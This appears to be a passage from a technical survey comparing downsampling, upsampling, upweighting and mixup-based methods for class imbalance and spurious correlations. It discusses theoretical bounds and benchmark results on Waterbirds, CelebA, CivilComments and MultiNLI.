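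1 / (200 [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3))

The expression in square brackets acts as an effective number of examples. For 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples it takes these values:

| Overlap τ | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.1 | 1,190 |
| 0.5 | 5,150 |
| 1 | 10,100 |

Downsampling keeps 200 examples whatever the overlap τ, so its guarantee stays at the order of n_min^(−1/3). This matches the lower bound when τ is well below n_min/n_maj, so downsampling is optimal there. At higher overlap, its guarantee is worse than the lower bound. This does not prove that another method can reach the lower bound in every case, but at τ = 1 the groups do not differ, so discarding data is clearly wasteful.

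How much groups overlap depends on what counts as a feature, though Chatterji and colleagues consider high overlap unlikely in real datasets. If the features are whole images, the Waterbirds groups in which bird and background match don't overlap with those in which they conflict. If the features encode only the kind of bird, the overlap is almost complete, because waterbirds make up about 23 percent of both the matching and the conflicting images. A pretrained network's features might fall anywhere between these extremes.

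In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on this point from fine-tuned networks. They fixed the total number of fine-tuning examples and varied one subgroup's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They repeated this for attributes such as sex, age and type of scan, in four image and text datasets.

Some subgroups' share of the fine-tuning data hardly affected accuracy on them. A chest X-ray classifier was as accurate on older patients when the fine-tuning data included none of them as when it included only them. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any of them. Neither a subgroup's rarity in the original training data nor the original model's accuracy on it consistently predicted how much its share mattered. Sensitivity to the share did correlate with how far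 apart the subgroups were in the pretrained network's features.

Alloula and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much changing subgroups' shares of the training data can affect accuracy on each subgroup when only the last layer is retrained on fixed features. The effect must be small if the subgroups have almost the same feature distribution within each class. The bound does not prove the converse, that accuracy must be sensitive to these shares when the subgroups are separated. Their experiments define subgroups by an attribute alone, so they do not directly test a correlation between attribute and class.

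### When a surplus helps

Extra majority examples can help by showing that a pattern in the minority class is accidental. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the class and occurs in half of all examples. The probability that all n minority examples share the same value is 2^(1−n). With ten examples this is 1 in 512, so among 2,048 such features about four would seem to characterize the class. Majority examples reveal these coincidences because about half of them also have the value that the minority examples share. This works only if the misleading feature is common enough in the majority class, so a copyright mark that appears only on minority images would go undetected.

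They tested the effect on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They fixed the minority class at 100 images and made the majority class k times as large. One hospital supplied 90 percent of the minority class and 10 percent of the majority class. Each training batch was class-balanced. The composition of the training set follows from these numbers:

| Surplus k | Minority class, that hospital | Minority class, elsewhere | Majority class, that hospital | Majority class, elsewhere |
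|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 900 |
| 30 | 90 | 10 | 300 | 2,700 |

Average accuracy over the four groups was lowest at k = 1, rose with a moderate surplus, and fell again at k = 30. Hackstein and Bender attribute the rise to better features and the fall to the effect of severe imbalance on training.

This does not contradict Chaudhuri and colleagues, because the extra examples differ. In their model, all of them come from groups in which class and domain agree. Here, a tenth of them are majority-class images from the misleading hospital, a group that grows from 10 to 300 and for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The results are also for average rather than worst-group accuracy.

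A larger surplus sometimes helped in their other experiments, which had no deliberately added hospital correlation. With 100 minority examples and balanced batches, increasing k from 10 to 30 raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on a smile-detection task from 77.6 to 81.3 percent. On Camelyon17, the score fell from 87.8 to 86.8 percent.

For linear classifiers, it can be best to discard only some of the extra majority examples. *Restoring balance* (Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues, 2024) derives exact learning curves for support vector machines on two imbalanced classes, assuming that both classes have the same covariance and that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. Imbalance mainly distorts the intercept. Accuracy averaged over the classes peaks when the training classes are equal in size, but a measure of ranking that ignores the intercept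 peaks away from balance. The best results came from removing some majority examples and adding minority ones.

### Comparing the guarantees

In *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, Xia and Klusowski (2026) compare undersampling with oversampling in a single framework. They treat the imbalanced data as a source distribution and a class-balanced version as the target, with the same distribution of features within each class. They assume a bounded loss and a model family that contains the correct probabilities for the balanced target.

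If there are N₁ minority examples, undersampling the majority class to the same size gives an excess loss at most on the order of that from training on 2N₁ examples drawn directly from the balanced target. Random oversampling (upsampling) has the same guarantee up to logarithmic factors. With 100 minority examples, both guarantees correspond to about 200 balanced examples, even if the majority class has 10,000.

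Xia and Klusowski recommend undersampling when computing power is scarce and oversampling when data are scarce, because oversampling uses the whole majority sample. The bounds alone do not establish that oversampling is more accurate, since both are upper limits with loose constants. They are also uninformative about partial undersampling, because keeping two majority examples for every minority example adds a term to the bound as large as the greatest possible excess loss.

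*Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues, 2025) gives a related bound, which shows how the benefit of surplus majority data can run out. The paper analyses SMOTE, which creates new minority examples by blending existing ones with their near neighbours. For models whose outputs change smoothly with the input, the bound includes one term that shrinks as the minority sample grows and another that shrinks as the majority sample grows. In a typical case these are proportional to 4/√n_min and 8/√n_maj. With 100 minority examples, increasing the majority from 100 to 10,000 reduces their sum from 1.2 to 0.48, and no further increase can bring it below 0.4. Blending also adds an error that shrinks very slowly when there are many features, so Xia and Klusowski generally prefer plain repetition to SMOTE.

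These guarantees require a model family limited enough that a good fit to the training data carries over to new data, so they give no useful bound for a network that can fit any labels.

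## Fine-tuning pretrained networks on four benchmarks

For large pretrained networks, the evidence on these remedies comes from experiments rather than theoretical guarantees. In 2021, Idrissi and colleagues ran a heavily tuned comparison on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues trained similar networks with standard settings and no early stopping, and found that class balancing gave quite different results. Much of the difference seems to come from when training stopped.

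### A comparison with equal tuning budgets

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the text. Four of the methods downsampled or upsampled either classes or groups. The other three were ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one network briefly and then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first one misclassified.

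Each method was tested on each dataset with 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Each combination was run five times, for 7,000 training runs in all. For each method, the combination and number of passes over the training data were chosen to give the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

| Method | Domain labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
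|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 74.1 |
| Class upsampling | no | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 76.2 |
| Class downsampling | no | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 69.6 |
| Group upsampling | yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.4 |
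| Group downsampling | yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 80.5 |

Balancing the groups raised the average by about 5 points over ERM, and discarding examples worked about as well as repeating them. Group DRO had the highest average only because of its result on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group downsampling averaged 82.2 percent, while group DRO and group upsampling both averaged 81.3.

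Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too crude for MultiNLI. Only 7 percent of its sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model must learn other features anyway. Group downsampling removes this weak shortcut but keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. The best upsampling runs stopped after two passes, which also limits what the network can learn. Group DRO, by contrast, can shift weight towards a group only as far as that group's loss requires. They illustrate this conjecture with a single hand-picked sentence pair.

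The other exception is class downsampling on CivilComments, which did 10 points worse than ERM. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that downsampling might leave out most of the worst group. The counts do not support this for the coarse version of CivilComments. Class downsampling keeps all the toxic comments and about 11,600 of the non-toxic comments that mention an identity, so every group still has more than 11,000 examples. The new group shares cannot explain the result either, because class upsampling produces the same shares and scored 67.5 percent.

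### What early stopping and group labels contributed

Idrissi and colleagues then selected models again under two restrictions. In one, they chose the model with the best average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. In the other, they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping. The table shows the original averages minus the drops they report.

| Method | Full tuning | Selected by average accuracy | Weak regularization, no early stopping | Minutes per pass |
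|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 | 39 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 | 64.2 | 74 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 39 |
| Class downsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 61.1 | 19 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 | 33 |
| Group downsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 39 |

Without early stopping and strong weight decay, group downsampling and group upsampling no longer tie but differ by 11 points. The theory of maximum margins predicts such a gap. The best settings on Waterbirds also fit the theory. Group upsampling did best with a weight decay of 1 and three passes, and group downsampling with a weight decay of 0.01 and about 175 passes.

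Group labels in the validation set matter even for methods that do not train on them. ERM loses almost 16 points without them. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.2 percent for ERM on CelebA with no group labels at any stage, against 79.7 percent in the tuned comparison. A new method can therefore appear to beat ERM by 30 points or by almost nothing, depending on which of these baselines it is compared with.

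Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that upsampling with early stopping is a kind of downsampling, because training stops after the network has been trained on all the minority examples but only part of the majority. They calculate that three passes on CelebA cover 44 percent of the majority, but their formula gives that figure after one pass and about 83 percent after three. Their best CelebA runs took six passes, enough to cover 97 percent. The comparison with downsampling works better for Waterbirds, where three passes cover about 64 percent of the landbirds on land.

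The times in the last column favour downsampling partly because its passes are shorter. A fairer comparison is the number of images processed, which is the length of a pass multiplied by the number of passes in the best runs. On CelebA, group downsampling processed about 45,000 images and group upsampling about a million. On Waterbirds, downsampling processed more images than upsampling, about 39,000 compared with 14,000. Idrissi and colleagues still recommend trying downsampling first, because it is usually faster and depends less on the other settings.

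### Collapse without early stopping

LaBonte and colleagues tested training without that tuning. They balanced only the classes, used standard settings and did not stop early. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a convolutional network with 88 million parameters, on the images and BERT Base, which has 109 million, on the text. They trained until the loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual.

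On CelebA and CivilComments, the datasets with the largest class imbalance (5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1), worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training under class upsampling and class upweighting, and ended no higher than without balancing. It did not collapse this way under downsampling. LaBonte and colleagues found that well-tuned early stopping seems to limit the drop, which would explain why Idrissi and colleagues got good results from class upsampling on the same datasets.

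They blame overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class. Over 20 passes through CelebA, class upsampling presents each image of a blond man about 67 times and each image of a non-blond person about 12 times. This explanation is more plausible for CelebA, which has 1,387 images of blond men, than for CivilComments, where the smallest group has 12,731 comments.

Balancing groups instead of classes does not prevent the collapse. In 2025 Hill and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and BERT Base with group-balanced versions of the three methods. Upsampling and upweighting again collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, and upweighting also collapsed on MultiNLI and declined slightly on Waterbirds. In their class-balanced runs, average accuracy stayed high and varied little between methods, so a developer who tracks only the average could miss a collapse.

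### Why class downsampling helps on CelebA and hurts on Waterbirds

Idrissi and colleagues advise against class downsampling. LaBonte and colleagues found that it gave the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA but by far the worst on Waterbirds. The group counts show what differs:

| Group | Examples before | Examples after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: non-blond, female | 71,629 | about 12,550 | 44.0% | 25.9% |
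| CelebA: non-blond, male | 66,874 | about 11,717 | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| CelebA: blond, female | 22,880 | 22,880 | 14.1% | 47.1% |
| CelebA: blond, male | 1,387 | 1,387 | 0.85% | 2.9% |
| Waterbirds: landbird, land | 3,498 | about 1,057 | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| Waterbirds: landbird, water | 184 | about 56 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds: waterbird, land | 56 | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds: waterbird, water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 22.0% | 47.5% |

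Blond men in CelebA belong to the smaller class, so class downsampling keeps all of them and more than triples their share of the training data. In Waterbirds, it discards 70 percent of the landbirds on water, a small group that belongs to the larger class.

The harm more likely comes from losing distinct images than from the smaller proportion of landbirds on water, which is the cause LaBonte and colleagues give. Class upsampling lowers that proportion to the same 2.5 percent but does much less harm, presumably because it keeps all 184 images.

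Having only 56 landbirds on water does not cause the problem by itself either, since group downsampling keeps the same number and Hill and colleagues found that it works well on Waterbirds. But group downsampling also keeps only 56 landbirds on land, whereas class downsampling keeps about 1,057. Class downsampling thus removes most of the counterexamples to the background rule while the rule still holds for 95 percent of the images.

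### Partial downsampling followed by upsampling

LaBonte and colleagues propose mixture balancing, which combines two methods to avoid the faults of each:

1. Randomly discard examples from the larger class until the classes reach a milder ratio, such as 3 to 1.
2. Upsample the smaller class in what remains, so that training batches contain equal numbers of each class on average.

A ratio of 1 to 1 in the first step gives ordinary downsampling, and keeping the original ratio gives ordinary upsampling. On Waterbirds, a 2 to 1 ratio leaves about 111 landbirds on water, twice as many as class downsampling does. On CivilComments, a 3 to 1 ratio makes each toxic comment appear twice per pass instead of 4.4 times.

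| Dataset | Best method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | mixture, 2 to 1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | class downsampling | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | mixture, 3 to 1 | 77.6% |

The mixture beat all three standard methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Its advantage on Waterbirds is small, because class upsampling alone reached 79.9 percent. On CelebA, the mixture reduced the collapse but did not match class downsampling. This is consistent with the group counts, since class downsampling removes no examples from CelebA's smallest group.

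Discarding some data was necessary. When LaBonte and colleagues instead kept all of it and sampled the larger class twice as often as the smaller one, the batches were still imbalanced and the method did worse than the mixture.

Developers can choose the ratio without domain labels. On all three datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy gave the same ratio as selecting by worst-group accuracy. This makes the method more practical than the results of Idrissi and colleagues suggest, though it has not had the same tuning budget as its competitors.

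### Upsampling and upweighting under stochastic gradients

Upsampling and upweighting have the same expected loss, but networks train on small random batches. *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) calculates how much the gradient varies from draw to draw under each method. The gradient is the vector the optimizer uses to update the parameters.

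Let s_g be the average squared length of the gradient for a single example from group g. With four groups, upsampling draws each group with probability ¼. Upweighting draws group g with probability π_g and multiplies its gradient by 1/(4π_g). The average squared length of the resulting gradient is:

- upsampling: Σ_g s_g / 4
- upweighting: Σ_g s_g / (16π_g)

Both methods have the same average gradient, so the one with the larger value is noisier. If s_g is equal in all groups, the ratio for Waterbirds is 7.35, the number of training images divided by the effective sample size (4,795/652). When the average gradient is small, a batch of 128 images under upweighting is then about as noisy as a batch of 17 under upsampling. If nearly all the gradient comes from waterbirds on land, the ratio rises to 21.4, the weight on those images.

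An and colleagues show with a one-parameter example how this noise can lead training to the wrong solution. The loss has two minima, a worse one at θ = −1 and a better one at θ = 1. Only the first group affects the loss near −1, and only the second group affects it near 1. The second group makes up 10 percent of the data but should count for 60 percent of the loss, so its weight is 0.6/0.1, or 6. The first group's weight is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

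Near θ = 1, every draw from the second group multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηw, where η is the learning rate and w the weight. Other draws leave it unchanged. The distance shrinks only if ηw is below 2:

| Method | Learning-rate limit at the better minimum | Learning-rate limit at the worse minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2 | 2 |
| Upweighting | 0.33 | 4.5 |

With a learning rate of 0.5, each weighted draw doubles the parameter's distance from the better minimum and moves it to the other side. A parameter that starts at 1.1 moves to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, which is in the worse minimum's basin. Under upsampling, each draw from the second group halves the distance to the better minimum.

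A smaller learning rate does not always solve the problem. In a second example with straight-sided valleys, An and colleagues prove that when the second group is rare enough, upweighting makes training more likely to end in the worse minimum than the better one, even at small learning rates. These examples are far simpler than a neural network, but they show how a correct weighted loss can still lead to the wrong minimum.

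Their experiments with small networks support the same conclusion. On bank records with 7.9 customers who declined an offer for each one who accepted, upsampling raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking, from 0.928 to 0.952, and upweighting raised it to 0.931. The experiment concerned classes rather than groups, and it used the optimizer's default settings, so a better-tuned learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

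Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found the same difference in language models. They trained a translation model on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. The variance of gradient lengths across batches was 0.62 with upsampling and 2.25 with upweighting. Upsampling lowered the validation loss faster, though both methods eventually reached the same loss. But in a similar experiment with French in place of Czech, strong upsampling overfitted the Romanian data before the model had finished learning French.

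Their remedy, Cooldown, upsamples rare languages strongly in the first half of training and then returns to the original proportions. A temperature τ controls the sampling, with each language drawn in proportion to its size to the power 1/τ. With τ = 1 the proportions stay as they are, and larger values bring them closer to equal. Cooldown switches from τ = 5 to τ = 1. On translation from English into nine languages, it gave these BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations:

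| Sampling | Languages with more data | Languages with less data |
|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 28.3 | 30.4 |
| Constant upsampling, τ = 5 | 26.6 | 32.4 |
| Cooldown | 28.1 | 32.4 |

Lowering the temperature halfway worked better for Romanian than raising it, although one heading in the paper states the reverse. A single switch also gave lower validation losses than two schedules that reduced the temperature in many small steps.

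Cooldown may not carry over to spurious correlations, because returning to the original Waterbirds data would again reward reliance on the background. Restoring the original proportions of languages does not reward a shortcut in this way. Like Cooldown, mixture balancing reduces repetition, but it keeps the classes balanced until the end of training.

The benchmark results only partly fit this account. If upsampling generally overfits sooner, it should collapse before upweighting does. But LaBonte and colleagues saw class upsampling and class upweighting behave much alike, and in Hill and colleagues' MultiNLI experiment only upweighting collapsed. Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting put too much emphasis on noisy minority examples, but upsampling gives those examples the same total emphasis. Noisier gradients could explain the difference, though nobody measured them in that experiment.

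### Retraining the last layer after a collapse

A network's features can remain useful even after its worst-group accuracy collapses. Hill and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had very poor worst-group accuracy on CelebA after class upweighting, and refitted its last layer on class-balanced held-out data. This raised its worst-group accuracy to within one standard deviation of that of the best fully trained network, which had used class downsampling. Fitting a linear layer to fixed features apparently avoids the instability that arises when the whole network is trained.

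Their conclusion that retraining helps mainly because the held-out data is better balanced did not change when they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were similar for Swin-Tiny, a transformer about the same size as ResNet-50.

*Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis at Georgia Tech, brings these experiments together and compares downsampling, upsampling and upweighting in both fine-tuning and last-layer retraining. It is not an independent replication, because most of its figures come from the papers by LaBonte and colleagues and by Hill and colleagues, both of which Zhang co-authored. The thesis reports that group-balanced retraining closes 70 to 90 percent of ERM's robustness gap on Waterbirds and CelebA.

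One figure in Zhang's thesis needs correcting. Zhang gives a correlation above 0.99 between worst-group accuracy and the balance of the held-out set on both CelebA and CivilComments. Hill and colleagues report a related correlation, between the worst-group accuracies of retrained and fully trained networks as the training balance varies. This correlation is above 0.99 on CivilComments but ranges from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA.

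LaBonte and colleagues also measured the spread of each group's features after class-balanced fine-tuning. Within a class, the minority group almost always varied more than the majority group along its main direction of variation. The Gaussian model of last-layer retraining has equal spread in every group, so its prediction of equal errors after balancing may not hold for these networks. The class with the larger difference in spread usually also had the larger accuracy gap, but this correlation does not show that the difference in spread caused the gap.

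### Larger pretrained models

Sagawa and colleagues found in their 2020 experiments that larger networks had higher worst-group error under upweighting. LaBonte and colleagues tested whether this also holds for pretrained networks, using six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million.

With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 percent among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 percent among models that did not. Zhang reports that, with mixture balancing on Waterbirds, ConvNeXt-V2's worst-group accuracy rose from 69.2 percent for the smallest model to 81.1 percent for the largest.

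Larger models did no better or did worse without balancing or with an unsuitable balancing method, and the decline was most severe on CivilComments. Beyond the point where models fitted all the training data, worst-group accuracy kept rising on Waterbirds and CelebA but fell slightly on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, even the largest BERT never fitted every training example.

The benefit also depends on the type of network. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated an earlier study of ResNets and added class balancing, increasing network size helped much more on Waterbirds than it had without balancing. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not change the effect of size. Pretraining may explain part of the contrast with Sagawa and colleagues, who trained their CelebA networks from scratch, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of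 pretraining.

These models are small by current standards, but recent work still uses similar ones. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares new methods against resampling on a pretrained ResNet-50 and BERT.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests much larger models that answer questions about images. Two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had the best accuracy on its anchor set, the questions on which its synthetic images are based. Both scored 37.9 percent, 3.2 points below random guessing. Prompting did not correct the errors, but fine-tuning on a varied set of spurious correlations improved accuracy on correlations that were not in the training data. A larger share of examples with spurious correlations in the fine-tuning set raised this accuracy further but lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The experiment varied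 only this share and did not compare downsampling with upweighting or upsampling.

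## Mixup experiments: how much comes from mixing and how much from resampling

The fine-tuning comparisons by Idrissi and colleagues and by LaBonte and colleagues did not include mixup. The main evidence for mixup comes from Yao and colleagues, whose selective mixup method, LISA (Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation), beat upweighting on four datasets. But choosing which examples to mix also changes each group's share of the training data, so the gain could come from either the mixing or the resampling.

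### LISA's two pairing rules

LISA combines cross-domain mixup with a rule that pairs examples of different classes from the same domain, called cross-class mixup here. For each batch, it applies cross-domain mixup with probability p and cross-class mixup otherwise. Yao and colleagues used p = 0.5 for Waterbirds, CelebA and CMNIST (coloured digits), and p = 1 for CivilComments.

They argue that both kinds of blend make the domain useless for predicting the label. Cross-domain blends vary the background without changing the label, while cross-class blends keep the background and change the label according to the mixing weight λ.

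The table gives their mean worst-group accuracies over three runs. Within-group mixup pairs examples of the same class and domain.

| Method | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Random-pair mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Within-group mixup | 24.0% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
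| Group DRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

LISA clearly did best on every dataset except Waterbirds, where it led upweighting by 1.2 points, less than upweighting's standard deviation of 1.3. Idrissi and colleagues nearly matched LISA's accuracy on Waterbirds with tuned group downsampling, reaching 89.1 percent. On CMNIST, LISA is close to the ceiling. A quarter of the labels in this version of the dataset are flipped at random, so even a perfect digit recognizer would score only about 75 percent.

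Used alone, cross-class mixup did slightly better than cross-domain mixup on the three datasets where LISA combines them. Yao and colleagues attribute this to strong spurious correlations, but their own measurements fit poorly. The correlation is only 0.31 on CelebA, and it is 0.87 on CivilComments, where they used no cross-class pairs at all. (They explain that choice by its eight domains.)

Another possible reason, based on the Gaussian model, is that cross-class blending reduces the noise but not the variation between backgrounds, so the last layer suppresses the background more strongly than under downsampling. In the earlier example with shifts at 60 degrees, the WGE is 11.5 percent for cross-class mixup with α = 2, 12.6 percent for downsampling and 16.8 percent for cross-domain mixup.

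Yao and colleagues tested whether LISA makes a model's predictions depend less on the domain by trying to predict the domain from the model's outputs. On Waterbirds, where the domain is the background, they were right 94.99 percent of the time after ordinary training and 90.28 percent after LISA. But bird and background match in 94.99 percent of the training images, so on data with those proportions, the background could be predicted with the same accuracy as after ordinary training even if the model recognized only the bird.

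The other measure avoids this problem by comparing the outputs for different domains within each class. The divergence on Waterbirds was 1.89 for ordinary training, 2.91 for random-pair mixup and 0.13 for LISA. The comparison did not include upweighting, so we cannot tell whether the mixing or the change in group shares made LISA's outputs more alike.

### Why random pairs do not help

Blending random pairs scales every variance and covariance by the same factor, k = E[λ²] + E[(1 − λ)²]. With unlimited data, a linear layer with squared-error loss therefore has the weights

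w = (k Var(X))⁻¹ × k Cov(X, Y) = Var(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, Y)

which is the ERM solution. Yao and colleagues show that the intercept does not change either, so the WGE is exactly that of ordinary training, whatever the distribution of λ.

On Waterbirds, random-pair mixup lowered the worst-group accuracy of deep networks by 7.5 points compared with ordinary training, probably in part because it often paired waterbirds on land with landbirds on land. On CelebA, the difference from ordinary training was within the variation between runs.

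CivilComments is an exception, where mixing random pairs raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points and lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 points. Neither the linear result nor the unchanged group shares can explain this gain.

### How pairing rules resample the data

Teney and colleagues point out that pairing each example with one from the other class balances two classes exactly. Suppose a share p of the examples belongs to class 1. The first examples in the pairs then have a class-1 share of p, and their partners have a share of 1 − p. The average is

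½[p + (1 − p)] = ½

In Waterbirds, for example, this rule turns 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds into 4,795 pairs with one of each.

With more than two classes the rule only reduces the imbalance. Suppose that there are C classes, that class i has share pᵢ, and that the partner's class is equally likely to be any of the others. Class i then makes up (1 − pᵢ)/(C − 1) of the partners. Averaging this with pᵢ gives a new share sᵢ that satisfies

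sᵢ − 1/C = [(C − 2) / (2(C − 1))] × (pᵢ − 1/C)

The factor in square brackets is 0 for two classes, ¼ for three, and just under ½ for many classes. The new shares therefore always lie between the original shares and equal shares.

To test resampling without mixing, Teney and colleagues put both examples of each selected pair into the batch, then dropped half at random to keep the batch size the same. Any difference from ordinary training must come from resampling, and any further difference when the pairs are mixed must come from mixing. They ran each method nine times with early stopping, using settings chosen for ordinary training, which may disadvantage mixup.

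### Results on five datasets

On Waterbirds, Teney and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of a ResNet-50. Random-pair mixup again did worse than ordinary training. The pairing rules ranked in a similar order with and without mixing, and the best one, cross-class mixup, only matched plain group-balanced resampling. A smaller set of experiments with fine-tuned networks gave similar results.

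On CivilComments, cross-class mixup was clearly the best selective mixup, but training on the same pairs without mixing them worked even better. No combination of resampling and mixing beat group-balanced resampling alone. Teney and colleagues list CivilComments among the datasets where mixing is useful, which is hard to reconcile with these results. They used a two-layer version of BERT. LISA beat upweighting by 3.4 points with DistilBERT, a much larger model, so the two findings may not conflict.

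In the other three datasets, the domains are time periods, and the test data come from later years. The measure is performance in the worst period rather than the worst group.

In the Yearbook dataset, a model must classify school portraits as male or female. Here mixing clearly helped on its own. Mixing pairs from the same class, whatever their period, did significantly better than ordinary training, even though it leaves the class shares unchanged. Adding class-balanced sampling gave the best result. Mixing random pairs was slightly harmful, so the benefit depended on mixing within classes.

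The arXiv dataset contains the titles of research papers in 172 categories. Sampling all the categories equally often did very badly because some categories are much more common than others in the test data. Cross-class pairing corrects only about half of the imbalance when there are this many classes, which may be why it did not do the same harm. Training on selected pairs beat ordinary training even without mixing. Mixing improved the results further by a roughly constant amount, but it lowered accuracy on data from the training period.

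The task in MIMIC-Readmission is to predict from hospital records whether a patient will return within 15 days. The larger class makes up 78.2 percent of the training data and 66.5 percent of the test data. Class-balanced sampling and unmixed cross-class pairs did equally well, as they should with two classes, and mixing the pairs helped a little more. The best method drew one example of each pair from class-balanced data and the other from the original data. The larger class then made up 64.3 percent of the examples, close to its share of the test data, and mixing these pairs made almost no difference.

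Mixing helped most clearly on Yearbook and arXiv, which test for change over time. On the two datasets scored by worst-group accuracy, it did no better than good resampling. In the 2023 version of their paper, Teney and colleagues attributed "much" of the improvement in earlier work to resampling, but changed this to "some" in the 2024 version.

Resampling towards equal shares helps only if the test data, or the measure of success, is more balanced than the training data. Worst-group accuracy always meets this condition because it ignores group sizes. Teney and colleagues tested the opposite case by swapping the training and test periods of Yearbook, so that the class imbalance grew between training and testing. After the swap, the methods that had previously helped made results worse.

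### Adding weights to mixup

If random pairs fail because they leave the group shares unchanged, weights could correct this without a pairing rule. Han, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *UMIX*, give each original example a weight w and train on random blends with the loss

wᵢ λ ℓ(f(x̃), yᵢ) + wⱼ (1 − λ) ℓ(f(x̃), yⱼ)

UMIX does not need group labels for the training examples. It first trains a model in the ordinary way and records how often that model misclassifies each example over a series of passes. An example misclassified in a fraction u of these passes gets weight 1 + ηu, where η is a tuned constant. Minority examples tend to get larger weights because the model gets them wrong more often.

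| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | no | 86.0% | 81.1% | 67.4% |
| UMIX | no | 90.0% | 85.3% | 70.1% |
| LISA | yes | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

The ablation in the main paper compares UMIX with unweighted mixup, using either random pairs or pairs from the same group. UMIX beat the random-pair version by 34 points on Waterbirds, which shows that the weights matter, but the ablation does not isolate the contribution of mixing. The closest comparison for isolating it is with Just Train Twice, which also emphasizes misclassified examples but does not mix them. UMIX beat Just Train Twice by 3 to 4 points, but the two methods also find difficult examples differently, so the gap may not come from mixing alone.

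Han, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift*, extend the method to known groups and show how the weights act. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the weighted loss is the same as an ordinary mixup loss multiplied by w̄ = wᵢλ + wⱼ(1 − λ), with the blended label replaced by

ȳ = [wᵢ λ yᵢ + wⱼ (1 − λ) yⱼ] / w̄

The weights therefore make the blend count for more and also move its label towards the minority example. For known groups, the weight is exp(C/√n_g), where n_g is the group size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 10, a waterbird on land has weight 3.8 and a landbird on land 1.2. A blend of 30 percent waterbird and 70 percent landbird then gets a label that is 58 percent waterbird. The usual inverse-frequency weights would make the label 96 percent waterbird, which describes the image poorly.

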